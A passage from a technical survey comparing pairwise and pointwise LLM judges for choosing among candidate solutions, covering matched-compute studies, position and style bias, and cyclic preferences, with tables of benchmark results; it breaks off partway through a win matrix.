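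Learning to compare programs also seems to have made the pairwise-trained model better at writing them. With a single attempt and no judge, it scored 2.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench-v5, 2.7 higher on v6 and 8.7 higher on CodeContests than a model whose training spent all eight generations per problem on writing solutions. It also beat V1-PointRL by about six points on CodeContests. A version that practised judging on solutions saved from before training, rather than on its current ones, did worse on all three benchmarks.

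### Repeating the comparison

Kwok and colleagues ran V1-Infer and a pointwise judge again, alongside their own method:

| Method | Calls per candidate | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Pointwise scores | 1 | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| V1-Infer | 3 | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| Kwok and colleagues' method | 2 | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

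V1-Infer again beat pointwise scoring, by nearly ten points on the HMMT. On SWE-bench Lite it led by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.0 in the original study, and it still used three times as many calls.

Kwok and colleagues' method also compares solutions in pairs, but it uses expected scores and a different schedule of comparisons. It arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, so that each appears once as the first solution and once as the second. It then compares the top few candidates, called pivots, with all the others. It picks the candidate with the highest average preference probability, which amounts to a Borda score based mostly on comparisons with the pivots.

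With 20 candidates per task on Terminal-Bench V2, this schedule scored 67.1% with nine pivots, close to the 67.4% of a full round robin. V1-Infer scored 64.6% with one comparison per candidate, 65.9% with five and 65.5% with seven, so more comparisons soon stopped helping. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and a two-point difference amounts to fewer than two tasks.

Buvanesh and colleagues came closest to matching costs. They generated 128 candidates per problem with GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3.5-4B, had the same model judge them, and measured the price of all tokens. The pointwise judge could score every candidate repeatedly. Their method, SCORPIO, splits the candidates into random groups of four and has the judge score each group in one call. It repeats this with new groups and averages each candidate's scores. In one round, the judge reads each solution once, as in pointwise scoring,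 but makes 32 calls instead of 128.

On the HMMT and a set of 100 puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of V1-Infer or pointwise scoring, whichever was better. On LiveCodeBench-v6, all three methods had similar peak accuracy, although Singh and colleagues had found a clear advantage for comparison on this benchmark. Both studies used GPT-OSS-20B as a judge, but the new test had eight times as many candidates and a stronger pointwise baseline.

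Buvanesh and colleagues also looked at how the errors arise. If a method ranks a wrong solution above a correct one with probability p, they split that probability into

$$p=p^2+p(1-p),$$

and call the parts squared bias and variance. At p = 0.3 these are 0.09 and 0.21. Repeated scoring shrinks the variance but does not correct a pair that the judge usually gets wrong. The researchers estimate that with enough scoring, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining errors. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

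The judge was less biased when it scored solutions together than when it scored them alone, in tests on HMMT and LiveCodeBench-v6 with random groups of one, two, four and eight. This is good evidence that comparison adds something repeated scoring cannot. Larger groups were not always better, as groups of eight increased the bias on LiveCodeBench-v6.

The study also found that random pairs reduced the variance faster than the close matches that V1-Infer's Swiss pairing produces, although close matches gave a lower bias on LiveCodeBench-v6. The five-problem advantage that Singh and colleagues found for Swiss pairing may therefore be specific to small pools or due to luck.

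### Judges trained both ways

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs of responses, 17,000 to chat requests and 5,000 to MATH problems. Both judges write out their reasoning. The pairwise judge is rewarded for naming the better response. The pointwise judge scores the two responses in separate calls, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and is rewarded if the better one scores higher. Unlike V1-PointRL's reward, this one does not push the scores of good responses towards the same top mark.

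On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, the pairwise judge built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 59.2% of the time and the pointwise judge 53.8%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72.9% and 65.0%. Nearly all of the gap came from pointwise ties, which these results count as mistakes. If a tie counts as half correct, the pointwise judges score 58.5% and 71.9%, against 58.8% and 72.6% for the pairwise judges averaged over both orders of the responses.

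The researchers also report a stricter measure, which counts a pairwise judge as right only if it is right in both presentation orders. On this measure, the small pointwise judge scored 53.8% and the small pairwise judge scored 43.9%, even after the pairwise judge was trained for consistency. The large pointwise judge scored 65.0% and the large pairwise judge 61.2%. This measure is too hard on pairwise judges, because one that guessed at random would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that gave random scores without ties would be right 50% of the time.

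The most useful comparison gives each judge 32 samples. The pairwise judge takes a vote over its verdicts, and the pointwise judge averages its scores for each response, so both read each response 32 times:

| Test pairs | 8B pairwise | 8B pointwise | 70B pairwise | 70B pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of PPE Correctness | 61.9% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| MATH | 76.6% | 71.6% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
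| GPQA (science) | 55.7% | 56.6% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 54.6% | 60.6% | 66.5% | 81.9% |

Overall, the two kinds of judge perform about equally. The pairwise judge does better in mathematics, though by only half a point with the larger model. The pointwise judge does better in programming, by up to 15 points, which is the opposite of V1's result. The J1 judges had no programming problems among their verifiable training examples, so the programming result may have more to do with how each kind of training carries over to new tasks.

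J1 tests single pairs, not a choice among many candidates. Results of this type do tend to carry over to that choice. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a correlation of 0.87 between models' average benchmark scores and their average best-of-N results. Its mathematics section predicted performance on GSM8K, MATH and a programming test especially well. However, this finding concerns differences between scoring models. It does not show that pairwise and pointwise judges with equal accuracy on pairs would choose equally well from 64 candidates.

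OpenDeepThink reports a much larger advantage for comparison. On 500 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, its judge was right 86% of the time when comparing the two and 59% when judging each program alone. But the pointwise judge was counted as right only if it labelled both programs correctly, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. A judge that labelled 77% of programs correctly, with independent errors, would score 59% on this test.

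### What the judge looks for

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, separated the effect of comparing solutions from that of the judge's instructions. They wrote five prompts that each cover one aspect of a solution, such as its logic or its units. In the pointwise version, the judge approves or rejects each solution with each prompt, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the pairwise version, solutions compete in a knockout tournament. The judge picks the better of two solutions with each prompt, and the one picked most often wins the match. A third method uses the same knockout, but the judge is asked only which solution is better, five times per match.

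The same small models did the judging in all three methods. These are the percentages of problems solved with eight candidates, on 150 AIME and 93 HMMT problems:

| Method | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 96.7 | 50.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 97.3 | 50.5 |
| Five checks, pointwise | 78.0 | 36.6 | 96.7 | 50.5 |
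| General question, pairwise | 69.3 | 31.2 | 95.3 | 49.5 |
| Five checks, pairwise | 82.7 | 39.8 | 98.0 | 54.8 |

When both methods used the same five checks, pairwise judging beat pointwise judging in all four columns, by 1.3 to 4.7 points, though the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for GPT-5.2 on the AIME. Giving the judge specific checks helped more than showing it a second solution. Pointwise judging with specific checks beat pairwise judging with a general question every time, by nearly nine points in one case.

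The pairwise checks also use more compute. Seven knockout matches, each with five checks in both orders, take 70 calls and involve reading 140 solutions, whereas the pointwise checks take 40 calls and involve reading 40. The pointwise method has only six possible scores, from zero to five approvals, and breaks ties at random. Three rounds of pointwise checks would have separated more candidates and still involved reading fewer solutions than the knockout.

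Guan and Du report that the scalar model in the table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led RewardBench 2 at the time. It beat the vote by at most about three points and tied with it once, so a top score on a reward-model benchmark does not guarantee much improvement over voting.

### More judging or more samples

A developer can also use the judge's share of compute to generate more candidates. For judges that write out their reasoning and score each solution separately, *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) recommends increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than the number of verifications per solution as the compute budget grows. If these rates are exponents, as is usual in scaling laws, a developer who doubles the verifications per solution should generate 2.8 to 4 times as many solutions. V1's test with 64 calls instead favored fewer solutions and more verification,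 since 16 solutions with 48 comparisons beat 32 solutions with one score each. The two results are compatible if the single scores were too coarse to pick out correct solutions from the larger set.

In mathematics, extra candidates also improve a vote when the correct answer is the most common one, and Montgomery and colleagues found that combining voting with a low-compute scorer worked better at equal computation until the budget was fairly large. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that no judge beat the majority vote when the vote was already close to the best possible result. It recommends checking this on labelled examples before using a judge.

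The same study adds a baseline that most others omit, in which the judge answers the question without seeing any candidates. On one benchmark, this was more accurate than having the judge select an answer, and it saved the compute needed to read the candidates. The baseline matters whenever the judge and solver are different models, because a strong judge may seem good at selecting when it is solving the problem again.

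### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree largely because they differ in how well they use the pointwise judge. The large gains for comparison come from tests in which that judge gave each solution a single whole-number score, so solutions often tied. When J1 averaged 32 finer scores, the overall difference nearly disappeared. When Buvanesh and colleagues repeatedly scored solutions with a pointwise judge, at the same cost as V1-Infer, V1-Infer's advantage on LiveCodeBench-v6 disappeared.

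Ties between pointwise scores do not explain all of comparison's advantage. Landesberg's judge could usually separate responses that it had scored equally, and in Buvanesh and colleagues' tests, joint scoring reduced bias, which more pointwise scores would not do. PairJudge RM's matched test against a written critic and GenSelect's test with a single judge also favoured reading solutions together, by a few points. Comparison therefore probably helps at equal compute, but by much less than V1's headline figures, at least for judges without special training.

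Training may further shrink the gap between pairwise and pointwise judging. A model that is only prompted has not been trained to score consistently from one call to the next, while J1's pointwise judge was rewarded for doing so. V1-PointRL was also trained, but its reward favoured extreme scores and it scored each candidate once.

A decisive experiment would train the same base model as a pointwise judge and as a pairwise judge, using the same solutions and rewarding both for correct ordering. Both judges would then choose from the same pools of 8, 32 and 128 candidates, with the same total spent on tokens. The pointwise judge would average its expected marks over repeated scorings. The pairwise judge would score random pairs in random order and average its marks in the same way, so the judges would differ only in whether they saw a second solution. In mathematics, the baselines would be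 plain voting, score-weighted voting and the judge's own answers.

It would also need many more problems than most of these studies used. Suppose that on 10% of problems exactly one of the two methods is right, and that one method is three percentage points more accurate. An experiment would need about 860 problems for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The HMMT set has 30 problems, and LiveCodeBench-v6 has 131.

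## When presentation order and surface features change the verdict

Swapping the order in which a pairwise judge reads two candidates can change which one it picks. This is called position bias. The usual test is to run the judge on each pair twice, once in each order. A judge that picks the same solution both times is consistent, while one that picks the same position both times has flipped its verdict.

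Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that most language-model judges favoured the first answer. Peiyi Wang and colleagues documented the same bias at about the same time. The judge in *JudgeLM* (2023) still preferred the first answer even though it had been fine-tuned for judging.

The share of flipped pairs does not measure bias on its own. If the judge picks the first solution in both orders on a share F of the pairs, and the second in both orders on a share S, then

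$$\text{flip rate}=F+S,\qquad \text{first-position rate}=\frac12+\frac{F-S}{2}.$$

A judge that is unsure but has no position bias picks the first solution half of the time, and its verdicts flip equally often in each direction. Some flips are random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated comparisons ten times in the same order and found flip rates of about 3% for one judge and 6% to 8% for another. Changing the order can have a much larger effect. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), one judge of edited images reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap, but only 10.5% when the same question was repeated.

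### Position bias in current judges

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is not. The judges gave a verdict and probabilities without a written explanation:

| Judge | Flip rate | Pairs, always first | Pairs, always second | Right in both orders |
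|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 1 | 2 | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.7% | 14 | 16 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 8 | 37 | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.6% | 9 | 77 | 68.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3% | 82 | 10 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.7% | 27 | 94 | 50.6% |

The best judge has almost no position bias, but cheaper judges still have a lot, and the direction varies between them. GPT-4.1 favours the first answer and Gemini 3 Flash the second. Claude Sonnet 5 changes its verdict on 30 pairs when the order is swapped, without clearly favouring either position. Reasoning models can also be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) predicted that three of them would each pick the first answer 45–55% of the time, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

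Guan and Du measured the bias on competition mathematics. When GPT-5-mini compared solutions written by GPT-5.2, it picked the first one 32% of the time on the AIME and 35% on the HMMT. By the formula above, it picked whichever solution came second in both orders for at least 36% of the AIME pairs, assuming it always chose one of the two. When the same judge compared Qwen3-8B's solutions to the HMMT problems, it picked the first one 68% of the time. The bias may reverse when a different model writes the solutions, so a developer cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

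*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the score a pointwise judge chooses can also depend on where that score appears in the list of options. Rearranging the list removes this bias, but it detectably improved agreement with people only for strongly biased judges.

### Close pairs and clear ones

Swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict more often when the answers are similar in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had small models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the pairs that teachers rated closest together and on 96% of those rated furthest apart.

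Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. One of their judges, Gemma-3-4B, kept only 22% of its verdicts after a swap, while GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking quality well, but overall consistency was not a reliable predictor.

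In mathematics, a flipped verdict between two correct solutions, or between two wrong ones, has no direct effect on accuracy. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, 72 of the 120 pairs are of this kind. Flips matter when one solution is correct and the other is wrong, a difference that is large but may be hard to see.

*Tampered ML* (2026) shows that presentation order can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can find the flaw in one of the options. Its judges chose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. In many cases, a judge picked the sound design in one order but not in the other. In those cases, the explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5.

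### Averaging the two orders

Suppose a judge would pick the better of two solutions with probability 0.6 if order had no effect, but putting a solution first raises its probability of being picked by 0.15. The judge then picks the better solution with probability 0.75 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. These average to 0.6, so judging the pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias, but takes twice as many calls to the judge.

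Choosing the order at random for each comparison also gives 0.6 on average, with only one call. The second call mainly reduces noise. One verdict in random order has a variance of 0.24, the average of two such verdicts has a variance of 0.12, and the average of one verdict from each order has a variance of 0.11.

This judge would flip on 52.5% of such pairs if it drew its verdicts at random with these probabilities. An unbiased judge that was right 60% of the time would flip on 48%, so the flip rate barely shows the bias. The first-position rate shows it clearly, at 65% for the biased judge and 50% for the unbiased one.

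Simple averaging recovers the original probability only if the bias adds and subtracts the same amount. *DIAL* (2026) describes models in which order instead enters the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i\succ j\mid i\text{ first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j+b)}}.$$

Suppose the bias adds b = 2 to the log-odds that the solution shown first wins. If the better solution would win 90% of the time without the bias, it now wins 98.5% of the time when it comes first and 54.9% when it comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 77%, so the better solution is still ahead, but averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 90%.

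The result is worse if one solution benefits more than the other from coming first. Suppose that, without any order effect, the judge would prefer a correct but terse solution to a wrong but polished one with probability 0.6. Coming first raises the correct solution's probability of being preferred by 0.05 and the wrong one's by 0.30. The judge then prefers the correct solution with probability 0.65 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average is 0.475, so the wrong solution wins even after averaging over both orders.

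In practice, averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders adds little accuracy. Li and colleagues tried this on 1,850 pairs from JudgeBench and RewardBench. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 87.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 92.6% to 92.9%. When a verdict flips with the order, one of the two verdicts is right, so a single call in random order is right half the time on those pairs. Averaging improves on that only if the judge is more confident when it is right. GPT-4.1 flipped on 11% of the pairs, so if it had always been more confident in its right verdict, averaging would have added between five and six points.

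### What flips do to Borda scores

Developers often treat a flipped verdict as a tie and give each candidate half a point. If the judge returns only a winner, this is the same as averaging the two verdicts. If it returns probabilities, rounding each one to a win or a loss before averaging loses information. In the example with 0.75 and 0.45, the better solution wins in one order and loses in the other, so it gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. A candidate with this advantage over each of 15 opponents would have a Borda score of 9.0 from the averaged probabilities, but only 7.5 from ties, which is the score of an average candidate. With this judge, rounding turns every advantage smaller than 0.15 into a tie and every larger one into a full win.

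A judge that may answer "equal" can also pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts these cases separately from full reversals. Averaging the two verdicts would give the named winner 0.75 points and its opponent 0.25.

Some evaluations discard pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped, which can change the winner. Suppose candidate A beats five opponents in both orders and has flipped verdicts against the other ten, while B beats 12 in both orders and loses to three. Without the flipped pairs, A's win rate is 100% and B's is 80%. Counting flips as ties, worth half a point each, gives A ten points out of 15 and B 12, so B is ahead.

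Asking about each pair only once creates a different problem if the order is fixed. In the earlier round robin with one correct solution among 16, the judge picked the correct solution over a wrong one 70% of the time. Suppose that appearing first now raises a solution's probability of being picked by 0.15, and that each prompt shows the two solutions in list order. If the correct solution is last on the list, its probability of winning each comparison drops to 0.55, so it averages 8.25 wins, while a wrong solution at the top of the list averages 9.55.

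A developer can instead fill the preference matrix by putting candidate i first for entry (i, j) and candidate j first for entry (j, i). With the biased judge, if i is the better solution, the entries are

$$P_{ij}=0.75,\qquad P_{ji}=1-0.45=0.55.$$

The entries for i over j (0.75) and j over i (0.55) add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Row sums still give the right order, because the bias adds the same 0.15 to every entry. Rounding creates a contradiction, because both entries are above one half and the matrix then records both that i beats j and that j beats i. LLaMA-Berry's rule allows this because it rounds each entry separately. The contradiction then creates a two-solution cycle in its transitive closure, although the tie-breaker applied afterwards would still put i ahead, since 0.75 is greater than 0.55. A judge that favours the second position could make both entries round to zero, so that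 the matrix records no win for either solution.

### Style and the case against comparison

Irrelevant features such as length, a confident tone and elaborate formatting can sway a judge, as order can. Some researchers argue that comparing solutions side by side makes this worse, because it is easier to notice a difference in tone than to check which solution is correct.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the two ways of judging on ordinary chat answers from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from a benchmark called LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instructions and the other looks better but does not. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human choice:

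| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Pointwise judging did better than pairwise judging on the adversarial pairs but worse on ordinary ones. Its advantage on the adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to two with GPT-4o.

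Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in an answer but chose that answer anyway. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer separately and then compare the two using both analyses. One task was to give an example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5-Turbo first chose a long list of applications over a description of a single robot vacuum cleaner because the list was broader. After analysing the answers separately, it identified that the task called for only one example.

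PREPAIR raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about three points. In a round robin of 16 candidates, PREPAIR adds only 16 calls to the 120 comparisons, because the system can reuse each candidate's analysis.

### A direct test of distraction

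In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) changed the style of answers while trying to keep their content the same. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, without correcting any mistakes. When the judge evaluated the pair again, it switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers and in 9% when scoring them separately. The pairwise judge read each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

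A judge can have a low flip rate and still be a poor judge. One that gave every answer the same score would never flip, but it would be useless for best-of-N. In a second test, where both answers followed all the instructions and a tie was the right result, separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs and direct comparisons on only 2% to 7%. But such coarse scores can hide real differences, as they did when Landesberg's judge tied most pairs of chat responses. If both solutions are correct, choosing between them by style does not reduce accuracy.

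A third test addresses part of this objection because it measured accuracy on pairs with a known better answer. In each pair, one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke one to three of them. Both methods usually picked the better answer. When the worse answer was rewritten in an assertive tone, pointwise accuracy stayed about the same, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. Comparing answers therefore made these judges more susceptible to a superficial cue.

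The judges were open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tests with known answers covered only instruction-following. The prompts asked the judges to analyse the answers, but Tripathi and colleagues leave testing judges that reason at length to future work.

### Judges that can check the answer

Li and colleagues found that style can have almost no effect on a strong pairwise judge's accuracy. They tested judges on 500 prompts from RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-6 Astra was right on 91.8% of pairs when the two answers had the same style, and on 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The accuracy of JEV, a cheap pairwise judge that returns probabilities and no text, fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. On mathematics pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer, JEV was 23 percentage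 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a pointwise model that gives each answer a single score, did worst. It was right on only 70.6% of the pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate, although it scored 94.0% on RewardBench. Scoring answers separately therefore does not prevent style from influencing a judge. One reason, according to Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, is that reward models learn from their training data that length and formatting go with preferred answers. A pointwise judge can then favor those features in every score it gives.

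These results compare different models, so they do not show how much style would affect GPT-6 Astra if it scored answers one at a time. They do suggest that a judge's ability to work out the right answer matters more than whether it sees one solution or two. In mathematics, a judge can redo the calculation, and the result does not depend on how confidently a solution is written. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea in its procedure for JudgeBench. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the system overrides the original verdict only if a separate pass, which solves the problem first, picks the same winner.

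Having a judge write out more reasoning does not fully remove position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without written reasoning, and found that leaving it out reduced the most extreme disagreements between the two orders. A likely reason is that a judge becomes very confident in an answer after arguing for it, so if swapping the order changes its verdict, it moves from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

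### Training against order and style

The simplest remedy in training is to randomise the order of the two solutions in each pair, so that the better one comes first half of the time. A judge then gains nothing from favouring one position. But rewarding correct verdicts may not remove a bias the model already has. In the earlier example, the judge is right 60% of the time on average whether or not it adds 0.15 to the first solution, so its average reward is the same.

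A consistency reward can fix this by paying only when the judge is right in both orders. If the judge is right with probability p + d in one order and p − d in the other, and draws each verdict independently, its expected reward is

$$(p+d)(p-d)=p^2-d^2 .$$

With p = 0.6, this is 0.3375 for a bias of 0.15 and 0.36 for no bias, so training now favours the unbiased judge.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Whitehouse and colleagues' J1 as an example of training that rewards consistency as well as correctness. J1's accuracy figures imply that, even after this training, the smaller pairwise judge was right in only one of the two presentation orders on about 30% of pairs, and the larger one on about 23%.

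To reduce the influence of style, Srivastava and colleagues add two kinds of artificial pairs to a reward model's training data. In one kind, a language model improves or damages a single relevant quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The other kind places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Because neither answer is relevant, the reward model learns not to prefer one for its length or polish. Together, the two kinds of pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% and accuracy on its reasoning section by up to 7.2%.

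## When pairwise verdicts form cycles

A judge that gives the same verdict in both presentation orders can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains why researchers usually count cycles of three. In a full round robin, any longer cycle includes three candidates that form a cycle themselves, so if there are no cycles of three, some ranking agrees with every verdict.

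Three win-or-lose verdicts have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would therefore produce a cycle in 1 triple in 4. If the candidates have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability a, independently, the chance of a cycle is

$$a^2(1-a)+a(1-a)^2=a(1-a).$$

If a judge gets each pairwise verdict right independently with probability a, the chance that three candidates form a cycle is a(1 − a), which is 25% for a = 0.5, 21% for a = 0.7 and 9% for a = 0.9. A round robin of 16 candidates contains 560 triples, so even a judge that is right 90% of the time would produce about 50 cycles per problem.

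A judge that rarely produces cycles may still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer solution would almost never produce a cycle.

### How a judge produces cycles

The formula above describes cycles that come from random noise, but order effects also cause them. If a judge always picks the solution shown first, and the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If each prompt instead shows its two solutions in list order, the same judge's verdicts reproduce the list and contain no cycles.

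Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how much the order of the responses matters in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo compared three similarly strong chatbots' responses to 805 prompts, reading each pair in both orders. The researchers averaged its probabilities across the two orders and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Swapping the order changed none of the three verdicts on 217 prompts, and the averaged verdicts were inconsistent with one another on only one of these. Swapping changed at least one verdict on the other 588 prompts, and the averaged verdicts were inconsistent on 67 of them.

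Asking the judge to reason in writing first made its verdicts less sensitive to order, but raised the number of inconsistent prompts from 68 to 153. Using a checklist of criteria without written reasoning lowered the number slightly, from 68 to 64.

Cycles can also arise when a judge weighs several criteria. *TAME* (2026) gives an example with three candidates scored on three criteria:

| Candidate | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
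|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

B beats A on two of the three criteria, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. Each criterion ranks the candidates consistently, but a majority vote over the criteria forms a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters. Guan and Du's tournaments, which decide each match by a vote over five checks, could produce cycles in the same way even if every check were consistent.

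A judge may also apply different criteria from one call to the next. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks had true answers: which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain. They remained when the prompt and the presentation order were fixed.

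Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches at random between several consistent rankings. They estimate that one small model used the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations. For two Gemma models, however, their fit gave only one ranking on each factual task, so switching does not explain every violation.

### Measured rates

Published inconsistency rates are hard to compare because studies count different things. When a judge can declare a tie, the three verdicts on a triple of solutions have 27 possible outcomes, 14 of them inconsistent. If wins, losses and ties were equally likely, 52% of triples would be inconsistent by chance.

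Contradictory ties are often reasonable. Suppose three solutions deserve scores of 7.0, 6.4 and 5.8, and a judge can only detect differences of at least one point. It will rate the first two as equal and the last two as equal, but prefer the first to the last. Brocai and Becker treated verdicts that flipped with the order of the solutions as ties, and found no strict cycles for any of their six judges, though one judge had contradictory ties in more than a quarter of triples.

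*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also records flipped verdicts as ties, but counts sets of four or five responses that contain any inconsistency. A set of four contains four triples, so its rate is higher than the rate for single triples. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, seems to leave out triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. If so, verdicts made by coin flip would form cycles in half of the remaining triples.

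Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted strict cycles among eight summaries of each of 30 articles. The table compares these results, with chance rates that assume equally likely outcomes:

| Study | Material | What counts | Measured | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Summaries | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, without ties | Chat responses | Cyclic triples | 0.2–2.9% | 25% |
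| Xu and colleagues, with ties | Chat responses | Inconsistent triples | 4.0–22.9% | 52% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers | Cycles among testable triples | 4.7–15.3% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mixed prompts | Inconsistent sets of four | 7.2–32.4% | 90% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics prompts | Inconsistent sets of four | 16.8–32.9% | 90% |
| Guan and Du | Competition mathematics | Inconsistent triples | 3.6–10.8% | 25% or more |

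All of these judges are far more consistent than chance, but many cases can contain a cycle even when the average rate of cycles is low. In Gupta and Kumar's study, between a third and two-thirds of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. For one article, 30% of the triples were cyclic, which is more than coin flipping would produce on average.

Their results also show that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Mistral-Small had a cycle rate of 4.1%, but its ranking of the summarisation systems had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking. If its errors were independent, that cycle rate would mean it was right about 96% of the time, so most of its disagreements with people must have been consistent with one another.

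Two of the studies include mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested three judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a small set of mathematics prompts, but asked them to judge general quality, including creativity and level of detail. Guan and Du's figures come from the two checks they used only on competition problems, one for edge cases and one for units. Neither study separates cycles that mix correct and wrong solutions from cycles among only correct or only wrong ones.

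### Harmless and harmful cycles in mathematics

If only correctness matters, a correct solution is better than a wrong one, but two correct solutions have no right order, and neither do two wrong ones. A perfect judge might choose at random within such pairs and produce many cycles. If two of eight solutions are correct, 20 of the 56 triples contain only wrong solutions. A quarter of those 20 would be cyclic, which is 9% of all triples and within the range that Guan and Du measured.

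These cycles do no harm. In the following matrix, R is correct, X, Y and Z are wrong, and 1 means that the row beats the column:

| | R | X | Y | Z | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
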